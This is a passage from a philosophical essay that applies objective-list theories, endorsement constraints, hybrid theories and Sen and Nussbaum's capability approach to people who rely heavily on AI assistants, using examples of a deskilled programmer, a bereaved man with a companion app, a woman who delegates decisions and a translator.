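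She has mostly given up practical reason. John Stuart Mill came close to describing her in *On Liberty* (1859) when he wrote that people who let others choose their plan of life need no faculty except an ape's power of imitation. He allowed that such a person might follow a good path and stay out of harm's way, but asked "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?"

That is a powerful question, but worth as a human being may be different from wellbeing. Aristotle argued that the human good lies in exercising reason well because reasoning is the characteristic human activity. Crisp objects that someone can be a fine example of a human being without doing what is best for themselves. Similarly, the woman could admit that people who make up their own minds are more admirable than she is, but deny that they are better off.

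Finnis suggests a better argument, because on his account people also take part in the other goods through practical reasonableness. A friendship or a career is more fully a person's own when they have worked out why they want it. The woman's replies to her partner are the clearest example. If the assistant decides what she should say about a quarrel, her partner learns what the assistant would say and little about her, which harms the relationship as well as her practical reason. A loss is harder to find in her purchases. If the assistant picks the washing machine she would have picked, practical reason seems to have been useful to her only as a way of getting a good washing machine.

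### The charge that lists are arbitrary

Critics suspect that objective lists are just lists of things philosophers happen to like. They may mean that nothing explains why the listed goods are good, or that there is no principled way to choose between rival lists. Fletcher replies to the first objection that every theory of wellbeing has to stop explaining somewhere. Hedonists have no informative account of why pleasure is good for us, and desire theorists have the same problem with getting what we want. Rice sees no conceptual reason to prefer a theory with a single good, and argues that demanding a property common to all goods begs the question against anyone who thinks there are several.

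These replies show that list theorists are no worse off than their rivals, but they do not help anyone choose between lists. If two people disagree about whether practical reason belongs on the list, each can run the two-lives test and report a different result. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, therefore tries to give the entries a common feature, which is that they are desirable. A good is desirable in this sense if and only if it meets five conditions:

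- Most people want it most of the time.
- Most people who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it beforehand.
- The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
- People who have it without noticing can come to appreciate what it does for them.
- People miss it deeply when they lose it.

The condition about lasting satisfaction excludes revenge, which many people want but enjoy only briefly. Reichlin argues that six goods meet all the conditions: friendship and other affectionate relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy or freedom, and health. Reichlin doubts that pleasure belongs on the list, because it tends not to last. Leaving it off would give the bereaved man's comfort less weight than Hooker would.

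Reichlin also plays down the disagreement between lists, claiming that friendship, knowledge and achievement appear on all of them. But Finnis has no separate entry for achievement, and Fletcher leaves out knowledge, suspecting that it benefits people only when it is itself an achievement or an exercise of virtue. The lists still overlap a lot, and Fletcher's reason for leaving out knowledge shows that list theorists can argue about an entry as well as consult their intuitions.

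The five conditions face a more serious difficulty. Reichlin holds that people's desires reveal what is good but do not make it good. But if desirability explains why the goods are good, and being widely wanted is part of desirability, then people's desires seem to be part of the explanation. Suppose that in forty years most people let assistants choose their jobs and do not miss choosing. If the conditions make things good, autonomy will have stopped being good for people, whereas if they are only evidence, autonomy may still be good but we will have lost much of our evidence for it. Reichlin would presumably take the second option, because the paper traces autonomy's value to the human capacity for making decisions. In that case, the goods are good because they suit human beings, and the five conditions are a way of finding out what does.

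### Alienation and the endorsement constraint

Peter Railton, whose Lonnie-Plus gives advice to the thirsty Lonnie, is also the source of the best-known objection to objective lists. In *Facts and Values* (1986) he wrote that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage them. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, observes that many philosophers think this expresses something true but that there is little consensus on how to understand it. As an argument against lists, it might go as follows:

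1. Something is good for a person only if they would find it at least somewhat attractive when rational and aware of what it involves.
2. List theorists hold that each listed good benefits everyone who has it.
3. Some people who have a listed good would find nothing attractive in it, even when rational and aware.
4. So list theorists count things as good for people when they are not.

Fletcher accepts something like the first premise but denies that the third is true of his own list. He agrees that a list would be alienating if it consisted of living in a certain kind of community or performing a certain social role, since people could loathe every minute of such a life. But he argues that achievement involves having an aim and friendship involves affection, so nobody can have these goods without some engagement. Reichlin replies that affection for a friend is not the same as wanting friendship.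 A man might become fond of a neighbour without ever having wanted a friend, and his fondness would not connect the friendship to anything he deeply cares about.

Reichlin replies that most reasonable people come to value the listed goods once they have experienced them. This is plausible for a shy person who has never had a close friend, but it is less useful for the three users, who have already had the goods and given them up. The bereaved man knows what it is like to have friends, and the woman used to make her own decisions. Reichlin allows that autonomy may be worth less to people who find decisions distressing, although it still has some value for them, and the woman may be such a person.

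A list theorist can also reject the first premise. Crisp points out that a theory could be both élitist and true. This answer is respectable in philosophy, but I doubt many developers would want to give it to a user who complained.

The endorsement constraint is more demanding than Railton's principle because it concerns what people actually value, not what they would find attractive under better conditions. Will Kymlicka, in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989), argued that people's lives improve only when they lead them "from the inside", guided by their own beliefs about what is valuable. Ronald Dworkin reached a similar view in *Foundations of Liberal Equality* (1990) by contrasting two accounts of how endorsement matters. On the additive view, friendship has value for you even if you don't endorse it, and endorsing it adds more. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin preferred,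 friendship contributes nothing to your life in itself unless you endorse it. Dworkin's example was a misanthrope whom other people love. If he thinks their love is worthless, it does not make his life better.

As *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* explains, Hurka distinguished a strong and a weak form of the constraint. In the strong form, a good has no value for someone who does not endorse it. In the weak form, it has some value, but less than it could have with their endorsement. Only the strong form conflicts with objective-list theory. The weak form is hard to deny, and list theorists can easily accept it, since they can say that a man benefits more from friends he treasures than from friends he takes for granted.

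Much of the strong form's appeal comes from examples like forced prayer, where making an unbeliever kneel and recite the words does not benefit them. But belief is arguably part of prayer, so the unbeliever is not praying and has not received the good. Fletcher's distinction between having a good and benefiting from it explains the example without any general constraint. It may even explain the misanthrope, who has other people's love but feels none in return, and so has no friendship.

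### Arneson's poet

Richard Arneson attacked the strong form in *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999). In his main example, Samantha has written an excellent poem but denies that it makes her life better, because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. The strong form implies that the poem adds nothing to her wellbeing. Arneson found this implausible, since people can withhold endorsement for confused reasons or for none, and a bad theory of art should not cancel a good poem's value. He agreed that she would be better off if she appreciated what she had done.

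A critic might say that the poem is a fine achievement and good for literature but not good for Samantha. Arneson answered by comparing two lives that differ only in whether they contain the poetry. He thought most people would judge the life with the poetry better for the person living it, even if she never came to value the poetry.

Arneson then considered a more lenient constraint, which requires only some positive attitude, such as wanting or enjoying the thing. This time Samantha deeply loves someone who loves her back, but she is a Stoic who thinks that attachment makes a life worse, so she neither endorses the relationship nor wants it. She gets plenty of satisfaction elsewhere. Arneson thought it absurd to say that the relationship does nothing for her. Reichlin doubts that the example is coherent, because Samantha cannot deeply love the other person if she does not endorse the relationship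 in any way. That objection seems hasty, since people do fall in love and sincerely wish they had not. But Reichlin is right that the example works partly because we picture Samantha caring about her partner despite her Stoicism, which makes the poem a clearer case.

Hooker describes a woman who did not choose a relationship and resented it for years, before coming to see it as one of the best things in her life. Hooker thinks she was right that it had benefited her all along, and that it would have done so even if she had never realised it. Her resentment was bad for her, and might have outweighed the benefit for a time.

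Arneson also tried to explain why the constraint attracts people. Endorsing something usually helps us benefit from it, since people who value their friends, for example, tend to call them. We can easily mistake this psychological fact for the principle that nothing can be good for us unless we endorse it. I find Arneson's case against the strong form of the constraint convincing for achievements, but less so for goods like prayer, where there may be no benefit left without endorsement.

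The case that the three users have lost something depends on Arneson's argument less than it might seem, because a person can approve of reliance without rejecting the good it displaces. The programmer may think coding well is worthwhile and still prefer to spend the time on something else. The bereaved man may value friendship as much as ever but find it too tiring this year. The endorsement constraint gives no reason to deny that either of them has lost something they value.

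Even a user who no longer values the good at all may have lost something by the endorsement constraint's own standard. Parfit imagines choosing an evening at home with *King Lear* over a party, when he would never have regretted either choice. He concludes that we should also count the preferences someone would have had in the alternatives, so a person who is glad of their life might still have had a better one. If the bereaved man had kept his friends, he would probably have been very glad of them, and those friendships would have met the endorsement constraint. He might therefore have been better off with them, even though he is indifferent to them now. A defender of Dworkin could insist that only his present values count, but would then need to explain why a loss stops being a loss when he stops caring about it.

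### Hybrid theories

Parfit ended his discussion with a compromise. He suggested that what is good for people might be having knowledge or mutual love while strongly wanting it, and that either part alone has little or no value. Hedonists think knowledge or love would not be good for someone who took no pleasure in it and did not want it to continue, and they conclude that only the pleasure matters. Parfit noticed that this does not follow, because the value might lie in the combination. According to *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, Robert Adams, Shelly Kagan and Susan Wolf have defended hybrid theories of this kind, on which a listed good does little or nothing for a person who does not care about it.

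A hybrid theory could be harsher on the bereaved man than a plain list, though it may sound more lenient towards users. His old friendships would do him little good while he did not care about them. The comfort he gets from the assistant would also count for little unless it came from something worthwhile, because hybrid theorists who follow Parfit discount pleasure in things with no value of their own. He could enjoy every evening and still have almost nothing in his life that was good for him. Hooker's example of a nightly drink is an objection to such theories, since the drink seems to do its drinker a little good although it is no great accomplishment, and an hour's comfort in grief is a stronger example.

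The philosopher Joseph Raz held a less strict theory, with the slogan "subjective engagement with objective value". He thought wellbeing consists in pursuing worthwhile goals wholeheartedly and successfully. People don't need to have chosen a goal or reflected on it, so long as they do not resent it and direct their own conduct in pursuing it. On this view, the woman could do very well in a job the assistant picked for her, if she works at it wholeheartedly. She would do less well in her relationship, because the assistant is directing her conduct there.

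*From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* defends a conditional objectivism that gives a person's attitude a smaller role. A listed good benefits people who are indifferent to it, and even people who reject it for bad reasons, as Samantha does. The only people it does not benefit are those who would still deny its value for their own lives after clear and informed reflection. The test is procedural because it depends on whether the rejection comes from ignorance, distorted thinking or unexamined prejudice, not on whether the person's values are correct.

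If the programmer is merely indifferent to losing the skill, conditional objectivism still counts it as a loss. The bereaved man's friendships probably still benefit him too, despite his indifference, since grief may be distorting his judgment. The woman is the most likely of the three to meet the condition, because she has thought about her arrangement. But she has approved of handing over her decisions, and may never have considered whether making them was valuable in itself. To reject practical reason in the way the theory requires, she would have to work out her own view of a good life without asking the assistant.

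## The capability approach of Sen and Nussbaum

List theorists and their critics disagree about whether the woman who lets an assistant make her decisions is worse off for not making them herself. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum judge people's situations more by their opportunities than by their satisfaction, so they would first ask whether she could still make those decisions herself. Both distrust satisfaction partly because of adaptive preferences, which form when people who have had little become content with it.

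A developer who judged reliance this way would be quite permissive at first, since people can leave a lot to an assistant without losing the ability to do it themselves, but would have to become stricter as that ability faded.

### From resources to capabilities

A functioning is anything a person actually does or is, such as riding a bicycle to work, being healthy or lying in the grass. The bicycle itself is a resource. In *Functionings and Capabilities* (2002), Basu and López-Calva point out that we can know that someone owns a bicycle without knowing anything else about them. We may need to know much more about them to know what they can do with it. Someone with a disability may own the same bicycle as a neighbour but be unable to ride it as far.

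A conversion factor is anything that affects how much a person can do with a resource. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) distinguish three kinds: personal factors, such as physical condition and literacy; social factors, such as discrimination; and environmental factors, such as climate. A bicycle is more useful in the Netherlands, with its cycle paths, than in a desert. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), Sen adds a person's position relative to others. He takes an example from Adam Smith, who noticed that the clothes people need to appear in public without shame depend on what everyone else wears, so being presentable can cost more in a richer country.

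A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes capabilities as what people can achieve if they choose to. Sen's example is Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. He was no better nourished than a famine victim, but he could have eaten, so their capabilities were very different even though their functionings were the same.

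An AI assistant is also a resource. It does little for someone whose employer blocks it, or for someone who cannot tell when its answers are wrong. Using it can change the user's own conversion factors more than using most other resources can. Riding a bicycle tends to make people better at riding, whereas leaving all coding to an assistant is making the programmer worse at it.

### Sen's notation

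Sen put these ideas into symbols in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985). If we leave out a step in which Sen converts goods into their useful characteristics, such as the nourishment in bread, the notation for one person is:

- *x* is a list of the goods the person has, and *X* is the set of all such lists the person could obtain.
- *f* is one way of using goods, and *F* is the set of all the ways of using them that are open to the person.
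- *b* = *f*(*x*) is the functioning vector, a list of what the person does and is as a result of using those goods in that way.
- *Q* = {*f*(*x*) : *f* ∈ *F*, *x* ∈ *X*} is the capability set, which contains every functioning vector the person could reach by choosing some obtainable goods and some way of using them.

Each vector describes a whole combination of doings and beings. This matters because people often have two opportunities but cannot take both. Someone may be able to work full time or look after a parent at home, but not both.

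A person can lose capability in two ways under the definition of *Q*. The economist Ortrud Leßmann illustrates them with the example of moving about, which requires either a bicycle and the ability to ride it or the money for public transport and the ability to use it. A thief who takes the bicycle shrinks *X*, and an injury that stops someone riding shrinks *F*. Similarly, a company that withdraws an AI assistant shrinks its users' *X*, and a programmer who forgets how to code has a smaller *F*.

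Sen introduces a valuation function, *v*, because the capability set does not show how well a person's life is going. The function gives each functioning vector a number. In a passage that Understanding Society's *Sen on well being* (2011) quotes, he says that only such a function can turn the vector into a single measure of wellbeing. Basu and López-Calva argue that judging someone's quality of life ideally requires both the set of options and the option the person took. For example, a man who stayed in Poland instead of going to Florida may have preferred Poland, or may have failed to get an American visa.

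Sen also thinks capabilities leave out part of what matters about freedom. He imagines Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening when authoritarian guardians of society order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, but the guardians have still violated her freedom, because the process was wrong. A programmer whose employer orders them to use an assistant they would have chosen has a similar complaint, even if the order doesn't affect their code or skills.

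### Nussbaum's ten central capabilities

Sen does not say which capabilities matter most, but Nussbaum does. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), Nussbaum lists ten that she thinks a life worthy of human dignity requires:

1. Life: being able to live to a normal age.
2. Bodily health: being able to have good health, enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: being able to move about freely, safe from assault, with choice in sex and reproduction.
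4. Senses, imagination and thought: being able to use one's mind in a way that an adequate education has informed.
5. Emotions: being able to love, to grieve and to form attachments.
6. Practical reason: being able to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on the planning of one's life.
7. Affiliation: being able to live with other people and show concern for them, and having the social bases of self-respect.
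8. Other species: being able to live in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: being able to laugh and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: being able to take part in politics, hold property and seek work on equal terms with others.

Practical reason is at stake for the woman and affiliation for the bereaved man, although the assistant may also help him to grieve, which Nussbaum lists under emotions. Coding is too specific to appear on her list, but the tenth item includes being able to use practical reason at work and to have relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. By Nussbaum's standards, a programmer who spends the day alone approving an assistant's output may have more reason to complain about the job than about losing the ability to code.

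Nussbaum argues that a just society must bring everyone above an ample threshold in all ten areas. Each nation sets the exact level. A surplus in one area cannot make up for a shortage in another, so a government that denies its citizens religious freedom wrongs them even if they are comfortable and well fed. If the bereaved man's opportunities for affiliation fell below the threshold, his comfort would not compensate. The theory gives much less guidance above the threshold. For example, a programmer who declines from excellent to average may stay above every threshold.

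When two capabilities conflict, Nussbaum asks what would end the conflict. Poor parents in India sometimes kept their children out of school because the family needed their wages. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more than the lost wages. A developer following this example would ask why the bereaved man has to choose between comfort and company before asking which matters more.

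Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation a special role because they organise the other capabilities and run through them all. She writes that people who are well nourished but have no power to plan their own diet and health are "being taken care of the way we take care of infants." Planning a life also means choosing among the other capabilities, so the woman's reliance affects her work, property and relationship together. Affiliation matters in a similar way, so jobs, for example, should come with decent relationships between the people who do them.

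Losing one capability can also damage others. Nussbaum cites two related terms from Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit's book *Disadvantage*. A fertile functioning tends to promote other capabilities, and a corrosive disadvantage tends to harm them. Wolff and De-Shalit consider affiliation fertile, which suggests that if the bereaved man lost his friends, he might also lose the people who would notice that he was ill or tell him about a job. A decline in the woman's practical reason could be even more corrosive, because she needs it to judge whether to keep relying on the assistant.

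### Why Sen refuses a fixed list

Sen has often discussed important capabilities, such as being well nourished, being able to move about and taking part in public life, but he objects to theorists fixing one complete list for every society. He does not see how anyone could choose the items and their weights without knowing what the list is for. He also thinks that citizens should help decide what goes on it, and that drawing up a list purely from theory prevents this.

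Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, replies that freedom is too vague a goal without a list. Some freedoms limit others, as factory owners' freedom to pollute limits other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. Some, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, are trivial. Sen answered in a 2001 public discussion that freedom is always good in itself, although people can use it badly. Nussbaum was not persuaded, because some freedoms, such as an employer's freedom to discriminate by race, are unjust by definition.

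Her reply is convincing for AI assistants, which give people a great many small new abilities, such as getting a limerick in forty languages. If we only counted freedoms, gains like this could hide a serious loss of practical reason, so we need some view about which freedoms matter. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen already has such a view, since his open procedure presupposes that deliberation is valuable. *Making Capability Lists* also defends Nussbaum's way of drawing up a list.

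Sen's worry about who writes the list is harder to answer when a company writes it. Nussbaum keeps her list abstract so that citizens, legislatures and courts can work out the details. An AI developer has users in many countries, and they did not elect it. If it adopted her list, it would have to work out most of the details itself.

### A political minimum

Nussbaum introduces her list "for political purposes only", as a set of entitlements that people with very different ideas of a good life can accept. It resembles an objective list of goods, but she does not offer it as a theory of wellbeing. The American Amish, for instance, think it wrong to take part in politics, but they can support everyone's right to vote. Nussbaum does not claim that voting would make an Amish person's life better. So her list does not show that a user who never exercises practical reason has a worse life. Sen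 is more willing to base a full assessment of people's quality of life on capabilities, though without a fixed list.

The entitlements are also primarily claims on governments. They still affect private companies, because Nussbaum holds that securing a right takes more than not interfering. A government must also act when private parties prevent people from exercising a capability. A state that followed her theory might therefore have reason to regulate assistants, but this would not show that a company should supervise its users.

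Nussbaum would respect people who prefer to live under an authoritarian religion or in an authoritarian relationship, provided that basic opportunities and ways out are firmly guaranteed. The woman's arrangement with her assistant seems mild by comparison, and she can cancel it in a minute. But she would then need to make her own decisions, so she has a real way out only while she can still make them.

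### Opportunities and achievements

A programmer who could still code but chooses not to has lost no capability yet. Sen and Nussbaum would compare the programmer to someone who is fasting, who could eat but chooses not to. Likewise, the bereaved man has lost no capability yet if his friends would still be glad to hear from him, and neither has the woman if she could choose her own job tomorrow. Hurka and other defenders of achievement might say that the programmer is already worse off for no longer doing something difficult well.

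Nussbaum prefers capabilities as a political goal because they leave people free to choose. She sees "a huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting the capability for health. She thinks functioning matters too, since capabilities would be pointless if people slept all through life. But she thinks governments should generally let adults decide which of their capabilities to use.

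The programmer may not keep the capability. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's developed abilities, from combined capabilities, which also require circumstances that let the person use them. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she describes essential capabilities as combining "internal formation with external possibility". A trained speaker living under censorship has the internal capability for political speech but not the combined one. Nussbaum adds that people usually acquire internal capabilities by functioning, and may lose them if they have no opportunity to function. The programmer has plenty of opportunities but does not take them, so the skill probably fades too.

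The bereaved man could lose his capability for friendship even if he doesn't change, because it depends partly on his friends, who may move away or stop expecting him to call.

It is also hard to tell when someone has lost a capability. Nussbaum admits that we usually infer what people can do from what they do. If the programmer has written no code unaided for three years, neither they nor anyone else has much evidence that they still can. They would have to try occasionally to find out.

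Nussbaum makes some exceptions to her preference for opportunities. Governments may require children to function in certain ways, as compulsory education does, because their capabilities as adults depend on it. By this reasoning, a twelve-year-old who could write an essay but has an assistant write every one should have to write some. Nussbaum also makes an exception for respect. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, then respects those who pay it back and humiliates those who keep it, and she thinks no government should offer anyone that choice. She also says nearly everyone who uses the approach would prohibit slavery, even when people enter it by voluntary contract.

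Nussbaum accepts that reasonable people disagree about how to treat adults who want to do things that may destroy their own capabilities, such as taking hard drugs. Richard Arneson has defended policies that make adults take up healthy lifestyles, but she and Sen reject such policies. Part of her reason for compulsory education still applies to adults, because some skills fade without practice. Unlike a child, an adult can decide that a skill is not worth the practice.

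### A translator with and without access

An example with invented numbers shows how reliance can affect a capability set. A translator's profession involves ten kinds of task, from menus to patents. She can do eight unaided and all ten with an assistant. After leaving most of her work to the assistant for three years, she can do only five unaided. A colleague starts with the same skills and uses the same assistant, but keeps in practice and can still do eight unaided. The table shows how many kinds of task each can do after the three years.

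| | Translator | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap access continues | 10 | 10 |
| Access rises to $400 a month | 10 if she pays, 5 if not | 10 if he pays, 8 if not |
| Access ends | 5 | 8 |

If cheap access continues, the two can do equally many kinds of task, and more than either could before. The translator has lost nothing if we judge by what she can get translated. This assumes that she can still catch the assistant's mistakes in kinds of work she can no longer do herself, and that the functioning we care about is producing a translation. If translating a poem oneself is a separate and valuable functioning, she may have lost it even though the assistant still works. Sen's notation does not specify which functionings to count, so the argument about whether difficult achievements are good in themselves comes up again.

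Suppose next that the price rises to $400 a month, the amount each of them spends on visits to family abroad. The translator can have ten kinds of task and no visits, or five and the visits. Her colleague can have ten and no visits, or eight and the visits. If both pay, they live in the same way, and someone who looked only at their functionings would see no difference between them. But he could have kept the visits by giving up only two kinds of task, while she would have had to give up five. He had to spend time practising to have that option, so he is not better off in every respect.

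If the translator loses access to the assistant, she can do five kinds of task, three fewer than if she had never used it. Whether her reliance has reduced her capabilities therefore depends on how secure her access is.

According to Nussbaum, Wolff and De-Shalit argue that people need capabilities they can count on in future. In their work with new immigrants in Britain and Israel, they found that security was overwhelmingly important to people's ability to use and enjoy their capabilities. Nussbaum illustrates the idea with Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who left an abusive husband. A loan from her brothers gave her opportunities for health and work, but they could call it in at any time or turn her out of the house. A later loan from SEWA, a women's organisation, was secure as long as she worked regularly and kept up the payments. Security requires that people can in fact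 count on a capability, so a government does not provide it by tricking them into feeling secure.

The translator's access is more like the brothers' loan, because the company can raise the price, change the assistant or withdraw it. Her access would be more secure if several companies sold equally good assistants, or if she could run one on her own computer.

We could include this risk by taking an average, though an average is a poor measure of security. If cheap access continues with probability *p* and otherwise ends, the translator can expect to be able to do 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 5*p* kinds of task. Someone who never used the assistant can do eight, which is fewer if *p* is more than 0.6. The colleague can expect 8 + 2*p*, which is more than either of them unless *p* is 0 or 1. But if a translator needs at least seven kinds of task to make a living, then even at *p* = 0.95 the first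 translator has a one in twenty chance of losing her livelihood, while her colleague has none.

### Dependence on tools and carers

One objection is that everyone depends on things that could fail. Translators already relied on dictionaries and electricity, and few people could feed themselves if the shops closed. If this kind of dependence is bad for people, almost everyone in a modern society is badly off.

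Nussbaum would agree that dependence is not a defect in itself. She criticises theories of justice that picture society as a contract between free, equal and independent adults. People depend heavily on others for their first ten to twenty years, many do so again in old age for up to twenty more, and some need care all their lives. She also rejects the idea that care is valuable only because it restores people's independence. In her view, people have a claim to support because of their needs, and do not have to earn it by being productive.

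So what someone can do unaided cannot be the general standard. Someone who gets around the city in a wheelchair has the capability to get around it, because combined capabilities always depend partly on a person's surroundings. For the same reason, the translator has the capability to do ten kinds of task while she has the assistant.

But Nussbaum also cares about how people depend on others. She objects to treating people as passive recipients of benefits, and this objection might apply to the woman who leaves her decisions to an assistant. Nussbaum allows a surrogate to exercise some capabilities for people with severe cognitive disabilities, even by voting on their behalf, but this is for people who cannot develop enough ability to choose for themselves, and the woman can.

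The bereaved man needs care, and for now the assistant may be giving him some of what he needs. It may also spare his friends some exhausting evenings. Nussbaum stresses that caring for dependent people takes time away from much else, and that women do most of it, often without recognition. But affiliation includes showing concern for other human beings, and he cannot do that by talking to an assistant.

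The translator also differs from most of Nussbaum's examples in that she could have avoided becoming dependent. She gave up three kinds of task, whereas an infant gives up nothing by needing care. Giving them up was not necessarily wrong, but it means we should compare her opportunities with those she would otherwise have had, as well as check that they are adequate.

### Applying capabilities to AI

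Ratti and Graves define AI ethics as the study of how AI tools affect Nussbaum's central capabilities. They propose that auditors ask which conversion factors a tool's users must have to benefit from it, and how its designers have accounted for them. One of their examples is an algorithm that used patients' past health spending to estimate how ill they were. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, because spending is a good sign of illness only among people who can get healthcare. They also imagine an AI tool that selects patients with diabetes to receive nutritious meals. Its designers should not assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave.

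An audit like this can identify people who will not benefit from a tool when they start using it. To detect the translator's problem, the auditor would also have to check how three years of use had affected her skills. Ratti and Graves come closer to the problem of reliance when they observe that technology can change how people understand a capability, as social media have changed ideas about personal relationships. The bereaved man might come to think that a friend is someone available at any hour, and he would then think less of his old friends.

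In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) build a formal model of when an AI system benefits someone. They add social conditions to Sen's notation and let *v* score each way of living on several dimensions, such as career and family, instead of giving it a single score. They define two subsets of the capability set *Q*. The first, *Q*∗, contains the ways of living that meet a minimum threshold for every basic capability. The second, *M*(*Q*, *v*), contains the best available ways of living according to the person's own informed and considered values. A way of living belongs to *M* if no other available one is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

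London and Heidari propose two necessary conditions for an interaction with an AI system to be morally permissible:

- The person must still have some way of living that meets every threshold, if they had one before. In symbols, *Q*∗ must not become empty.
- For each option that was in *M* beforehand, the person must still have an option that is at least as good by *v*.

The first condition is close to Nussbaum's threshold, while the second is closer to idealised endorsement because *v* represents what the person values when well informed. The conditions rule out serious harm, but a system can meet both and do little good. For example, a smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for their phone to play music may provide only a weak benefit. To count as assistance, a system must improve people's basic capabilities or help them advance their life plans, as when a small business owner uses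 AI to build web pages.

On the first day, the translator's assistant easily meets both conditions. The translator can do more than before and has lost nothing, and if translating matters to her, the assistant is advancing her life plan. The three years are harder to assess, because London and Heidari model people's capabilities at the time of an interaction and treat their personal characteristics as fixed. They acknowledge that the choice of time span is ethically significant. If we count all three years as one interaction, the second condition still holds while access is cheap. It fails once access ends, assuming the three kinds of task she lost were part of the life she most valued.

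Taken literally, the second condition would also forbid the company from taking the assistant away from her colleague if he valued all ten kinds of task, because he would go from being able to do ten to being able to do eight. Yet he could still do as much as if the assistant had never existed. Anyone who applies the model to reliance therefore has to choose a starting point as well as a time span.

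London and Heidari do recognise that when people depend on a system for something essential to their basic capabilities or life plans, a fault in it can do them serious harm. They also warn that a firm controlling an essential service could coerce its users into giving up more personal data by threatening to lock them out. The translator would find such a threat harder to resist than her colleague.

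They also treat people's values as fixed and leave changes in values to later work. This assumption is reasonable for a single request but less so for the woman, who has consulted an assistant about nearly every choice and may have come to value different things as a result.

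## When reliance shapes the judgment that endorses it

If years of consulting an assistant have changed what the woman values, her approval of the assistant may be one of the changes. This possibility is the basis of the strongest argument against endorsement tests:

1. When people reflect on whether to approve of their reliance, they use their abilities, their standards and their knowledge.
2. Reliance can weaken those abilities, lower those standards and reduce that knowledge.
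3. So reliance can lead people to approve of it on reflection when they would not otherwise have done so.
4. In some of these cases, what they have lost was good for them.
5. An endorsement test counts reliance as acceptable if the person approves of it on reflection.
6. So an endorsement test can accept reliance that harms people, and can accept it because of the harm.

Most tests are more likely to detect a harm as it gets worse, but an endorsement test might become less likely to detect harmful reliance as the reliance shapes more of the user's judgment. People who think approval makes things good for someone will reject the fourth premise, since on their view a man who no longer wants friends has lost nothing. But they should still worry about whether the approval is really his.

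The argument applies to the three users to different degrees. The programmer may no longer recognise elegant code, and so may underrate the loss, but can still think clearly about money, time and what to want from a job. The bereaved man's judgment is more at risk. His friends were the people most likely to tell him he was hiding away, and after a year with a companion that never tires or interrupts, he may expect more of human company than any friend could give. The woman's judgment is most at risk, because she is losing the ability she needs for reflection.

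### Sour grapes and contented widows

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster named this kind of problem after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If all that mattered were getting what one wants, the fox would lose nothing by going without the grapes. Elster objected that the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he cannot have them, so it is hard to use his preferences to justify his going without. Elster called preferences formed this way adaptive preferences.

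Some adjustment is deliberate. A fox who set out to acquire a taste for lower-hanging fruit would be doing what Elster called character planning. *Sour grapes and character planning* adds that the planner, unlike the self-deceiver, ends up with coherent preferences. The programmer may be a planner who has decided to care about designing software instead of writing it. The bereaved man would be more like the self-deceiving fox of the fable if he told himself that his old friends were always rather shallow, but felt a pang whenever he heard they had met without him.

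Sen was more concerned with people whom hardship had taught to expect little. They have "learned to keep their desires in line with their respective predicaments", he wrote, in a passage that *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* quotes. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) repeats his best-known figures, from India in 1944, after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although more of the widows were malnourished. A government that went by people's complaints would have treated the men first. The example is convincing partly because doctors can measure malnutrition without asking anyone how they feel, whereas there is no such measurement of the woman's practical reason.

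Nussbaum thinks Elster was wrong to judge preferences by how people form them. We often adjust our preferences without noticing and are better off for it, as when adults stop minding that they will never be great opera singers. She instead judges a preference by its content, and considers it suspect when someone prefers to go without something people should have, such as one of the ten central capabilities.

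Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) considers both content and circumstances. On Khader's definition, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, a modest standard that people from different cultures could accept.
- The person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
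- We believe that the person might give it up after examining it and living in better conditions.

The programmer's preference is not adaptive by this definition, because people can flourish without writing code. The bereaved man may meet the first condition if he has nobody left, and perhaps he meets the second, if grief counts as an unfavourable circumstance. Nobody can be sure about the third without talking to him. Khader was writing for development workers, who have a similar reason to talk to poor women before deciding what is wrong with their lives.

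*The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but argues that using the word "preference" conflates beliefs, choices, desires and values. The bereaved man's choices may have adapted while his values stayed the same. In that case he doesn't need persuading that friendship matters, though he might need an easier way to see his friends than a long dinner.

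### When contentment is not a warning sign

Many disabled people say that they are happy and would not wish their disability away, but some people dismiss this as adaptation, saying that disabled people have merely got used to something bad. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, objected that anyone who thought it bad to be gay could use the same reasoning to explain away gay people's happiness. The reasoning is also circular, at least on Nussbaum's account, because we can call the preference adaptive only if we already assume that disability makes a life worse. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes added that people who disbelieve speakers out of prejudice against their group do them an injustice, and that majorities have a terrible record of judging how well minorities' lives are going.

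A contented user of a companion app could make a similar complaint. Many people find it pathetic to confide in a chatbot, but their reaction is not evidence that the user has been harmed.

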